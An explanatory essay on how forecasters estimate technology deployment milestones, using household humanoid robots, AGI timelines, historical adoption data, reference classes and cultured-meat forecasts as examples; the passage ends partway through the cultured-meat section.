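# Why forecasters give low odds to fast technology deployment, and what AGI timelines change

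## Deployment milestones and how forecasters put probabilities on them

Technology forecasters estimate when a technology will arrive and how widely people will use it. Much of their work concerns deployment milestones, which are stated levels of real-world use or output that a technology must reach by a stated date. For example, a milestone might be that 10% of US households own a general-purpose humanoid robot by the end of a given year. Forecasters give each milestone a probability, which is usually low for a new technology with a near deadline. Part of the reason is that several steps come between building a working machine and getting it into mass use.

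### Five events that are easy to confuse

A working prototype is a machine that does its task at least once, under conditions its makers choose. The first sale comes when an outside customer pays for one. A useful product works well enough, at a price low enough, that ordinary buyers keep it. Rapid growth begins when sales multiply year after year. Mass use means that a large share of possible users have the technology. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through its possible users, from first sale to mass use.

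Humanoid robots are on sale, but their usefulness is in doubt. According to Fortune (2026), more than 50 companies were building humanoids in January 2026. The Norwegian startup 1X rents out a household model for $499 a month, and the Chinese firm Unitree sells its G1 for $13,500. In a comment in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, professional forecaster Ľuboš Saloky considers humanoids experimental, citing their energy use, speed, cost and poor dexterity. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) describes humanoids as promising for specialized industrial and healthcare roles, a much narrower claim than that they would be useful in any home.

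Shipments can also grow rapidly without reaching mass use. Bank of America, in the forecast that Fortune reports, expects annual robot shipments to climb from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. At a constant growth rate, that makes about 2.4 million robots over the five years. If each went to a different American home, fewer than 2% of the country's roughly 130 million households would have one.

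Forecasters give these events very different odds and dates. By July 2026, 112 people had answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, on a website where anyone can enter forecasts. They gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. One such model at that price is enough for the question to resolve Yes. In October 2025, 18 forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) expected a robot that can safely change a baby's diaper in July 2041, while 53 people on a related question expected a reliable general household robot in August 2032. Yet the 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) estimated that buyers would take 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031,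 which is earlier than the other group expected a reliable household robot to exist. These groups are small and may simply disagree, but it is quite possible for both forecasts to be right, since people do buy products before they work well.

In probability terms, mass use implies a first sale, so mass use by a given date cannot be more likely than a first sale by that date. That is nearly all that one forecast reveals about the other. The exact relation is

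P(mass use) = P(first sale) × P(mass use, given a first sale).

The last factor is a conditional forecast, a probability that assumes some other event does or does not happen. If the chance of mass use given a first sale is 2%, then good news that raises the chance of a first sale from 74% to 99% raises the overall chance of mass use from about 1.5% to about 2%.

Investment is an equally poor guide to deployment. State of AI, an investor-run site that reviews its own failed predictions, says its failed prediction on humanoid robots judged the product correctly but got the investment wrong. Funding for humanoids rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025, while the site had yet to see evidence that customers would renew after their pilot projects.

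### The parts of a forecasting question

A forecasting question specifies a quantity, a threshold, a deadline and a source that settles the answer. In Metaculus's question on whether Tesla will mass-produce humanoid robots, the quantity is the number of humanoids of one identical model that Tesla has manufactured, the threshold is 1,000, the deadline is January 1, 2028, and the source is "credible reports". To count, a robot must have two legs, two arms, a head and a torso, and be operated by AI without direct human control, so even ten thousand remote-controlled robots would not produce a Yes. The community estimate from 151 forecasters was 10%. Because a thousand qualifying robots standing in a Tesla warehouse would be enough for a Yes, this is not an estimate of whether robots will be part of everyday life, although the headline could suggest that.

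Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend that question writers define their terms, fix units and dates, prefer regularly published data, and name a fallback in case the data stop appearing. They also include psychologist Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could tell definitively whether the event happened. For example, a question about the US's place in a named GDP ranking passes, but one about whether the US will "decline as a world power" does not. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* also raises the issue of whether the writer wants a forecast of the true answer or of what the named source will publish. These can differ, for instance when a survey undercounts.

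Sometimes a question's resolution rules decide the answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster Dan Mayland explains how he estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for these seven mathematical problems, and the question counted one as solved only once the institute said so. The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. A proof therefore had to be published before the end of 2025 to count for the 2027 date, and a correct AI proof in 2026 would be too late. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030.

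Forecasts can also shift with a question's wording, even when the event hardly changes. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One version of a question was about when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another was about when they could do so for every *occupation*. Both included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they are so far apart, but they note that only the task version included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science, and that the occupation version came after questions about particular jobs.

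*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the occupation figure as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The instruction rules out that reading, and the mistake shows how easily even specialists confuse capability with deployment. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the gap persisted in the newest round of the survey, which the research group AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, with dates of 2042 and 2098.

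The same survey also found an effect of question format, which is more directly relevant to deployment milestones. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. For the task version, the 50% date was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. Milestone questions nearly always use the first format ("how likely by year T?"). The format may therefore explain part of the low probabilities, although the survey covered capabilities rather than deployment, and its respondents were AI researchers with no particular training in forecasting.

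The choice of who settles a question matters too. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey, and in one round it asked panelists what percentage of the panel would in 2030 pick "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. Its report at first presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The pseudonymous writer titotal showed why this does not follow. Take a person who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and who expects the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. For that person the chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is

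0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36.

The share of panelists who choose it is yet another number. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the point had no large effect on its findings.

### Terms for reasoning from past cases

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with the present one. For a home robot, it might be every household appliance that went on sale in the United States after 1900. The *base rate* is how often the outcome occurred within that class. If 4 of 40 such appliances (invented figures) had reached a tenth of homes within ten years of going on sale, the base rate for that outcome would be 10%.

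Forecasters take the *outside view* when they predict from similar past cases and the *inside view* when they predict from the details of the case at hand. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) use both. They compare robots with reference classes, or sets of similar past cases, and they also examine how long factories take to build and how many components suppliers can deliver.

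Forecasters have to choose how to group past cases, and they can disagree about how to interpret even a single case. Mathematicians have solved one Millennium Prize Problem since the list came out in 2000, and Mayland's interviewer proposed a base rate of about one solution every 25 years. Mayland objected that the problems are much older than the prizes, by his estimate about 100 years old on average, which makes the rate of progress look considerably slower.

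The *S-curve* is the usual path of diffusion: a slow start, a fast middle and a flattening near saturation. Mayland, for example, placed American robotaxis at the beginning of the steep part. A common formula for it is the logistic curve,

share in year t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where K is the final share of users, r sets the speed, and m is the year in which the share passes half of K. Long before m the curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, with a constant doubling time (the time a growing quantity takes to double). Early sales figures therefore fit a niche product about as well as a universal one.

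### AGI and AGI timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. A single system that could replace an accountant, a lawyer and a software engineer at their desks would roughly fit. Some surveys define AGI more strictly than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. An October 2026 poll used a looser definition, a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% of the 103 researchers polled answered that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează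 asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Neither definition requires physical skill, so AGI in either sense could arrive before any robot on the market can reliably load a dishwasher.

An *AGI timeline* is a person's probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It separately estimates how long such AI would then take to spread through workplaces.

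People often shorten a timeline to its median year, which can mislead. The median expert on the LEAP panel in April and May 2026 gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median year of 2050, which press accounts might quote alone, holds only on the assumption that this happens; on the same assumption the experts gave 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. (The multiplication is rough, because it combines medians of different answers.)

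### Forecasters and their scores

Superforecasters are people with top accuracy records in scored forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and his collaborators gave the name to the most accurate 2% of participants in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, and the company Good Judgment Inc now certifies others. The Forecasting Research Institute includes 60 superforecasters in LEAP, alongside more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists. Large surveys of AI researchers reach far more people, but Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents may lack both general forecasting skill and expertise in the non-technical factors that shape AI's path. This is a serious limitation for deployment questions, because deployment also depends on regulation, factories and household budgets. Anyone can forecast on open platforms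 such as Metaculus, but questions about robots there sometimes attract only about twenty people.

Tournaments commonly grade forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Someone who gives a milestone a 10% chance scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if it doesn't happen and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does.

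If the true chance is 10%, a 10% forecast has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. A forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.13, and a forecast of 0% has 0.10, so forecasting the true chance gives the lowest, and best, expected score. A forecaster who says 10% and then sees the milestone reached takes a heavy penalty, but may have judged the odds correctly. Checking that takes a long run of questions.

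### A humanoid robot in one household in ten

Will at least 10% of US households, or about 13 million homes, own a general-purpose humanoid robot by December 31 of year T? A nationally representative household survey would settle the question. Manufacturers' sales figures would be a weaker fallback because they include replacements and second robots in the same home.

Robotics and Automation News (2025) cites a definition of humanoids as general-purpose, bipedal robots that resemble people in form. For the household question, the robot must also do several unrelated chores without a person steering it. These criteria exclude robot vacuum cleaners, machines on wheels and humanoids that depend on a remote operator. The count also leaves out robots in factories and hospitals and robots that their owners have thrown away. A home with two robots counts once. Long-term rental counts as ownership,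 because companies such as 1X already offer robots on monthly contracts, and a country where all household robots were rented would otherwise be recorded as having none.

The forecast is a curve that gives the probability of reaching the milestone by each year T. A milestone reached by 2035 has also been reached by 2040, so the probability cannot fall as T moves later. How steeply the curve rises depends on how fast ownership can grow from its present level near zero and on the forecaster's AGI timeline.

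## How long technologies have taken from invention to mass use

Most technologies that are ordinary today took decades to go from a first working model to general use. Forecasters can use these durations as a first estimate of how soon a new product could reach a tenth of households. The durations vary greatly between technologies and depend on which events a study treats as the start and end.

### From the laboratory to widespread use

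Gross, Hanna and colleagues traced 13 innovations from invention to widespread use in their 2018 paper *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*. They measured the time from a product's first laboratory-scale test until the number of units in use, or installed capacity for power stations, first reached 20% of its highest recorded level. That time ranged from 20 years for the flat-screen LCD television to 69 years for the car, with a median of 32.

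| Group | Invention to first sale | First sale to 20% of peak use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products for new markets (car, cathode-ray television, cash machine, video recorder) | 21 | 16.5 | 35.5 |
| Replacements (mobile phone, LCD television, lithium-ion battery, compact fluorescent and LED bulbs) | 10 | 15 | 27 |
| Electricity generation (gas turbine, wind, nuclear, solar) | 24 | 19 | 43 |
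| All 13 | 18 | 18 | 32 |

The figures are medians in years, so the two stages do not add up exactly to the total.

Replacement products reached widespread use about eight years sooner than products for new markets, but nearly all of the difference arose before the first sale. For a product already on the market, such as a humanoid robot, the relevant period is from first sale to widespread use. Among consumer products, that period ranged from 8 years for the video recorder to 46 for the car. With only four or five products in each group, one unusual case can move a median by several years.

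The finishing line also makes the car look oddly slow to spread, because the number of cars kept growing for most of the century, along with population and income. Americans had a record 258 million household vehicles in 2014, and they reached 20% of that, about 52 million, in 1954. But half of US households already had a car in 1925, according to The Pietist Schoolman's *The Spread of Technology since 1900* (2012), a blog post that lists when various goods reached 10%, 50% and 90% of homes. Gross and colleagues also point to the car's price, which was far higher relative to income than that of any other consumer product in their sample. Price may slow the spread of humanoid robots too, at least at current levels.

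An earlier version of the study covered 14 innovations. The UK Energy Research Centre, which ran the project, describes the working paper in *A review of the evidence on the time taken for new technologies* as a draft of the findings later published in the journal. Gopalakrishnan (2017), a business columnist, reports the draft's averages as 39 years overall, 29 years for innovations that replace existing products and 42 for those aimed at new markets. Gross's slides on the 14 innovations, *Innovation in energy*, give slightly lower averages of 26.8 and 40.8 years for the two kinds of consumer product. The slides put power generation in a separate group, with an average of 50 years, and this may explain the difference.

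The median for power generation was 50 years in the slides and 43 in the published paper. The slides measured the time until a technology supplied 20% of a country's electricity, while the paper measured the time until it reached 20% of its own peak capacity. The choice of definition can therefore affect the median as much as the kind of product does.

### The slow early years

A technology's *formative phase* is the period between its first use and the start of its rapid growth. *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) estimated the length of this phase for 16 technologies that produce or use energy, from steam engines to mobile phones. In its main estimate, the phase starts with the first commercial product that led to a continuing series and ends when 2.5% of potential adopters have the technology.

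On this measure the formative phase lasted 22 years on average. The shortest was 4 years, for a refinery process called fluid catalytic cracking, and the longest was 85, for the stationary steam engine. Without the steam engine the average falls to about 18 years. Mobile phones took 14 years, washing machines 15, cars 23 and electric bicycles 35.

For American households, 2.5% is about 3.3 million homes, a quarter of what the 10% robot milestone requires. A household robot with an average formative phase would need about two decades from its first continuous production to reach even that level. This estimate is loose because it depends on when the phase is taken to start and end. Bento and Wilson also tried other start and end points, such as the first prototype and the year when the number of manufacturers peaked. The average was 75 years when they used the earliest start and the latest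 end for each technology.

Bento and Wilson then looked for reasons why some formative phases were shorter. The size and initial cost of a single unit did not explain the differences, but technologies that could easily replace an existing one tended to have shorter phases. Wind turbines, for example, could feed into existing electricity grids, while cars needed new infrastructure. Bento and Wilson sorted the technologies by their own judgment, so another researcher might have grouped some differently.

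New technologies can also spread slowly at first when nobody has to build a factory. In an article on VoxEU, Pezzoni, Veugelers and Visentin traced 10,782 new combinations of technologies in European patents and counted the later patents that reused each one. A combination took about 6 years on average, and up to 17, to reach 10% of its eventual follow-on patents. Combinations of dissimilar or unfamiliar components took longer to catch on but eventually led to more patents. These figures measure reuse by inventors, who adopt an idea well before the public can buy anything based on it.

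### American households

For the robot milestone, household ownership is a closer comparison than power stations or patents. The most widely used collection of ownership figures is Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017), which combines more than a dozen sources and covers 1860 to 2019. Its series are not fully comparable. Our World in Data's *Technology Diffusion (Comin and Hobijn (2004) and others)* defines the smartphone figure as a share of adults and most appliance figures as shares of households.

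The table below gives approximate dates for nine products.

| Product | Start year | 10% of households | 50% of households | Years to 10% | Years to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 1914 | 1946 | 38 | 70 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 1910 | 1924 | 28 | 42 |
| Radio | 1922 | 1926 | 1931 | 4 | 9 |
| Black-and-white television | 1938 | – | by 1954 | – | 16 |
| Color television | 1960 | 1966 | 1972 | 6 | 12 |
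| Microwave oven | 1972 | 1980 | 1985 | 8 | 13 |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 1994 | 2000 | 11 | 17 |
| Internet | 1993 | 1994 | 2001 | 1 | 8 |
| Smartphone | 2007 | – | 2012 (users, not households) | – | 5 |

Most of the 10% and 50% dates come from The Pietist Schoolman. The date for black-and-white television comes from McGraw-Hill Education's *We've Gotta Have It* (2013), which puts ownership at 0.05% of homes in 1946 and 56% in 1954. Asymco's *When will smartphones reach saturation in the US* (2012) predicted that smartphones would pass 50% that year, and the table counts smartphones from the first iPhone.

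The start years are even rougher estimates. Those for radio, color television, the microwave oven and the mobile phone come from the blog post *Regarding the graph of technological adoption* (2008). It repeats dates from the designer of a New York Times chart, who considered that version of his graph partly guesswork. Total Retail's *How quickly have consumers adopted media technology* cites census data on how long each medium took to reach half of homes. Counting back from its figures gives 1876 for the telephone and 1993 for the internet. Electricity is dated from Thomas Edison's first power station in New York, and television from the first electronic sets on sale to the public.

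Seven of the products have a date for reaching 10% of households, and their median time to get there is 8 years. Bento and Wilson's average is much slower, at 22 years to reach 2.5%. The results differ partly because the two samples contain different technologies and partly because they use different measures. Mobile phones, which appear in both, took 14 years to reach 2.5% of potential adopters in Bento and Wilson's data but 11 years to reach 10% of US households in the table. A household counts if it has one phone, even if several people live there, so the share of households with a phone can rise well ahead of the share of people with one.

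Once these products had reached 10% of homes, most spread quickly. Radio and the microwave oven took five more years to reach half of homes, color television and the mobile phone took six, and the video recorder took two. Some successful appliances spread more slowly. Dishwashers reached 10% of homes in 1963 and 50% in 1996.

### When the clock starts

How long television took to reach mass use depends on the start date. The Russian scientist Boris Rosing used a cathode-ray tube for an electronic television display in 1912, American shops first sold electronic sets in 1938, and sales to ordinary homes grew rapidly after the Second World War. By 1954 more than half of American households had a set. Television therefore took 42 years to reach half of American homes counting from Rosing's display, 16 years from the first shop sales, and 8 years from the start of the postwar growth.

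The time a technology takes to reach mass use depends on the starting date chosen. McGraw-Hill Education dates the first mobile phone service to 1947, when AT&T offered a system that could carry only three calls at once. The mobile phone took 53 years from that date to reach half of US households, but only 17 years from 1983. For solar power, Gross and colleagues start with the silicon cell that Bell Laboratories developed in 1954 and get 55 years for Germany. Starting with the demonstration of the photovoltaic effect in selenium in the 1870s would add about 75 years.

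The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* suggests counting time only from when an invention is technically possible, good enough for practical use, and sellable at a price someone will pay. By this standard, early light bulbs were prototypes because they burned out too quickly, as were early threshing machines because they broke down too often.

By that standard, the clock for household humanoids may not have started, since it is doubtful whether current models are useful enough. A later start shortens the measured duration but does not bring the milestone any closer, because a wait of unknown length comes first.

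The main danger in using these figures is mixing different starting points. Television took 8 years to reach half of homes counting from 1946, when the product worked well and broadcasters were ready to expand, but 16 years counting from 1938, when the first sets went on sale. The first humanoids for rent are closer to the sets of 1938, so a like-for-like forecast would add 16 years to the date of the first household humanoid, or add 8 years to the date when robots reach the stage television had reached in 1946.

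### Software on devices people already own

The internet reached 10% of US households about a year after it became readily available, far sooner than any other product in the table. Many of its first users already had a computer and a telephone line, an advantage that radio and the telephone lacked. Home computers had spread much more slowly. The Altair, which McGraw-Hill Education calls the first true personal computer, came out in 1975, and computers reached 10% of homes in 1985 and 50% in 1996.

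Software can spread quickly because a company can send a copy to each new user at almost no cost, and the user does not have to buy or install a machine. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months after OpenAI released it in November 2022. Those people already had phones or computers with an internet connection, whereas a manufacturer would have needed longer to make and deliver 100 million new devices.

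A person can start using a chatbot within minutes, but before a company can rely on one, it may have to connect it to its records, check the quality of the output, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The number of people who have tried an AI product is therefore a poor guide to how quickly businesses will reorganize their work around it.

Hardware that connects to existing equipment also has an advantage. The video recorder, which went from 10% to 50% of homes in two years, plugged into a television that most buyers already owned. A household robot could use existing sockets and wireless networks. Better software could make robots more useful to their owners and persuade other people to buy one, but someone would still have to build and pay for a robot for each home.

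### Is adoption speeding up?

The apparent trend toward faster adoption in the household table depends heavily on the telephone and electricity, which both required companies to run wires to individual houses. The telephone took 70 years to reach half of homes, while the smartphone took about five to reach half of users. But radio took nine years in the 1920s and early 1930s, less than the microwave oven or the mobile phone took half a century later. The time from 10% to 50% of households also hardly changed. It was five years for radio and seven for the internet.

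Of the 13 innovations in the study by Gross and colleagues, the seven that date from before 1960 took a median of 44 years to reach widespread use, and the six later ones took about 26. This also suggests acceleration, but the two groups contain different kinds of technology. All four electricity technologies are in the older group, and they spread slowly for reasons that have little to do with the period, such as the long life of existing power stations.

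The study's dates also bias the durations of recent innovations downward. The study appeared in 2018, so an innovation from 1988 could have a completed duration of 30 years at most. A slower one would still have been spreading and would not normally have entered the sample. LED bulbs are the one exception, and they make the bias worse. They had not reached the 20% mark by 2016, when they made up 0.6% of the bulbs in UK homes, but the medians include them at 24 years, as if they had finished. Gross and colleagues say that a larger sample, spread more evenly over time, is needed to confirm the trend. They also note that products whose sales are still growing look faster than they are, because 20% of today's number is less than 20% of the eventual peak.

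Bento and Wilson found no clear shortening of formative phases in more recent technologies. They cite earlier studies of consumer durables that found no acceleration, but also one by Golder and Tellis that found products introduced after the Second World War took off sooner after launch. This mixed evidence gives forecasters little reason to assume that a new appliance will spread much faster than the microwave oven did. The case for faster adoption is stronger for software, although that may only be because people now own more devices that can run it.

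### Adoption in other countries

Most of these durations come from countries that adopted a technology early. Gross and colleagues, for instance, measured wind power in Denmark and solar power in Germany. Worldwide use takes longer because most countries begin later. Economists call the time between the invention of a technology and its first use in a country the *adoption lag*. According to Comin and Mestieri (2014), this lag is very important because most companies in most countries do little research of their own and are mainly concerned with getting better technologies that already exist elsewhere.

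Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries differ about five times as much in their use of a typical technology as in income per person. These gaps in use have closed at an average rate of 4% a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years. The rate was three times as high for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. This is probably the best evidence of acceleration, but it concerns how quickly other countries catch up with the leaders. The leaders may be adopting new technologies no faster than before.

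Comin and colleagues also found that diffusion no longer follows the logistic S-curve when the measure includes how intensively people use a technology. This would matter for robots, because a home counts toward the 10% milestone whether its humanoid cooks and cleans every day or sits unused.

Countries that adopt a technology late can still deploy it slowly. Wind power in Ireland took 19 years to go from the first commercial wind farm, in 1992, to 20% of the country's electricity capacity, according to University College Cork's *How long does energy innovation take*. The historical average for that stage is 20 years, so Ireland gained little from the experience of countries that had begun earlier. In Britain, by contrast, a new type of gas turbine already in use abroad became widespread within five years of 1990, when restrictions on burning gas for electricity ended. A single obstacle can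 therefore cause a long delay, and a forecaster who knows of that obstacle can do better than one who knows only the average.

### The technologies that never made it

A more basic limitation of these studies is that they include almost only successes. Gross and colleagues chose technologies that had become widespread in at least some markets, partly because good data were available for them. All 16 technologies that Bento and Wilson studied had reached the mass market, and so had every product in the household table. This is *survivor bias*, the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from only the members that succeeded.

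A sample of successes can show how long success takes, but it can't show how likely success is. The probability of reaching a milestone by year T is

P(reached by T) = P(ever reached) × P(reached by T, given that it is ever reached).

The historical durations give information only about the last factor. In an invented example, 100 new household products go on sale, 20 eventually reach a tenth of homes, and 12 of those do so within ten years. A researcher who looks only at the 20 successes will find that 60% reached the milestone within ten years, but a product that has just gone on sale has only a 12% chance of doing so.

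Failures are hard to count because most leave little trace. The Roots of Progress points out that an invention without a market is unlikely to appear in history books. One exception is movable type, which printers in Korea used before Gutenberg but which did not spread from there as his press did. More recently, Concorde carried paying passengers at supersonic speeds from 1976 to 2003, but no other supersonic airliner replaced it when it retired.

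Other technologies stalled for decades and then recovered. Wind power and electric bicycles were both first used in the 1890s, but continuous commercial production did not begin until almost a century later, in Denmark for wind power and in China for electric bicycles. Bento and Wilson's main estimates exclude this waiting period and give wind power a formative phase of only 15 years. Mobile phones stayed marginal for more than three decades after AT&T's 1947 service. During these waits, a forecaster would have had trouble telling any of these technologies from a permanent failure.

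Survivor bias affects some forecasts more than others. If a product is already in 5% of homes and sales are rising, it has passed the stage at which many others fail, so the durations of past successes are a better guide. Household humanoids are in almost no homes, so the median of 8 years from first sale to 10% of homes only estimates how long they would take if they succeed. To estimate the probability that they reach 10% by a given date, a forecaster has to multiply the probability based on past successes by the chance that humanoids succeed at all.

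## Choosing which past technologies to compare with

To estimate the chance that household humanoids succeed at all, a forecaster has to choose a set of past products that includes failures. Which products they choose can change the estimate more than any later calculation.

### The argument for starting from past cases

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out the argument in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). People who plan a project think mostly about the project itself and give little weight to how similar ones turned out. Their plans therefore tend to be too optimistic, an error that Kahneman and Tversky named the *planning fallacy*. As a remedy, they proposed that forecasters choose a class of similar cases, find out what happened in them, make an intuitive estimate for the present case, and then move that estimate toward the class average. The size of the move depends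 on how well intuition predicts outcomes in the field:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average),

where r is 0 if intuition is worthless and 1 if it is perfect. Suppose that similar appliances took 20 years on average to reach a tenth of homes, and that a forecaster's intuition says 8 years for household robots (both figures invented). If r is 0.25, the corrected estimate is 17 years.

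Kahneman and Dan Lovallo introduced the terms "inside view" and "outside view" in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Their best-known example is a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a curriculum expert on the team how similar groups had done. The expert, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later.

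A forecaster who looks only at the details of a case can allow for just the problems they think of, but the time past cases took includes delays that nobody foresaw.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this idea into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*. For guidance that the British Department for Transport issued in 2004, he and the consultancy COWI compared the budgets of past transport projects with their final costs. They advised rail planners to add 40% to a budget if willing to accept a 50% chance of overspending, and 57% if willing to accept only a 20% chance.

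The procedure suits railways because there are many similar ones, and governments record both planned and actual spending. A forecaster of household technology has far fewer comparable cases and poor records of the failures.

### One product, many classes

Every product belongs to many classes, and the base rate may differ between them. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. John Venn described it in the nineteenth century in *The Logic of Chance*, where he noted that a person has countless characteristics and so belongs to countless groups with different death rates.

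A humanoid robot is a home electronics product, but also an expensive machine with many moving parts. A forecaster could reasonably compare it with the video recorder, which spread quickly, or with the car, which took several times as long.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But narrower classes contain fewer cases, and the narrowest class that fits household humanoids contains only products whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Reichenbach's rule also doesn't settle which class to prefer when two overlap and neither contains the other. For example, a humanoid fits both "appliances that cost more than $10,000" and "appliances that do housework."

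In *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that the problem affects all the main theories of probability, not only the one that defines a probability as a frequency within a class, as some philosophers think. People who regard probabilities as degrees of belief, for example, still need to say which evidence a reasonable belief should rest on. Hájek concludes that conditional probabilities are the basic ones. On this view, a product's chance of success given that it is home electronics and its chance given that it costs as much as a car can both be correct, because they are conditional on different facts. A forecaster who wants a single number still needs a way to combine them.

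### Loose analogies

In his 2021 essay *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo observed that people had come to use the term "outside view" for much more than reference class forecasting, including extending a trend line, deferring to the opinion of a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting any conclusion that sounds strange. Some of these methods may be good, but the evidence for reference class forecasting does not automatically support them. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the term and naming the method used.

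His criticism applies to much casual talk about new technology. Someone who says that household robots will fail to reach mass use, as home 3D printers did, has offered one analogy. To turn it into a base rate, they would have to define a class of technologies that includes 3D printers, list its other members, and count how many reached mass use. Without that work, an opponent can answer with an analogy to smartphones, and neither side can settle the argument.

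One reply to the reference class problem is to use several classes and weight them:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where each p is the base rate in one class and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose that the chance of reaching a tenth of homes within ten years is 10% for household appliances, 25% for home electronics and 2% for earlier home robots (all invented). A forecaster who gives these classes weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 gets about 11%. Another, who thinks a humanoid is more like electronics than an appliance, might use 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and get about 15%. They would have been much further apart if each had picked a single class. The weights remain a matter of judgment, although critics can at least see them and propose others.

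A more demanding approach is to identify what caused the outcomes in a class and check whether the same cause applies to the present case. The video recorder, for example, benefited from equipment that people already owned, and a household humanoid would too. The comparison fails if recorders also spread quickly because they were cheap.

### Eight forecasts of cultured meat

Producers grow cultured meat from animal cells in tanks called bioreactors. Its supporters and critics have compared it with very different technologies, so it is a good example of how the choice of class affects a forecast. In late 2021, Neil Dullaghan and Linch Zhang of the research organization Rethink Priorities collected forecasts of how much cultured meat would be sold in a year by 2031, 2036 and 2051. They wanted to know whether donations could help cultured meat replace a significant amount of farmed meat. They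 asked mainly about volume because price can be misleading, since a company with enough investment can sell small amounts at a loss.

Eight people answered: five highly ranked Metaculus forecasters, one cultured meat scientist, and Dullaghan and Zhang themselves. The six outside panelists had just under three weeks to do 15 hours of paid work and could not see one another's forecasts. Dullaghan and Zhang also started independently, but then discussed and revised their answers.

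They combined the eight answers by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). For eight forecasters with odds o₁ to o₈,

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × o₈)^(1/8),

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds).

If two forecasters answered 5% and 50%, their odds would be 1/19 and 1. The pooled odds would be about 0.23 and the pooled probability 19%, compared with 27.5% for a simple average. The method gives extra influence to forecasts near 0% or 100%. One reason to want this is that a forecaster who moves from 5% to 1% has changed their mind much more than one who moves from 50% to 46%.

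| Cultured meat sold in a year | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 tonnes | 15% | 22% | 46% |
| Over 1 million tonnes | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| Over 10 million tonnes | not asked | 3% | 18% |
| Over 50 million tonnes | not asked | not asked | 9% |

Even the lowest threshold is demanding for a new industry, though it is tiny compared with the 545 million tonnes of meat and seafood the world produces each year. The entire US supply of plant-based meat in 2020 was between 90,000 and 180,000 tonnes. Dullaghan and Zhang estimated that 50 million tonnes would be 5% to 7% of demand in 2051. A product counted only if more than 51% of its meat came from cultured cells, so plant-based burgers with a little cultured fat did not qualify.

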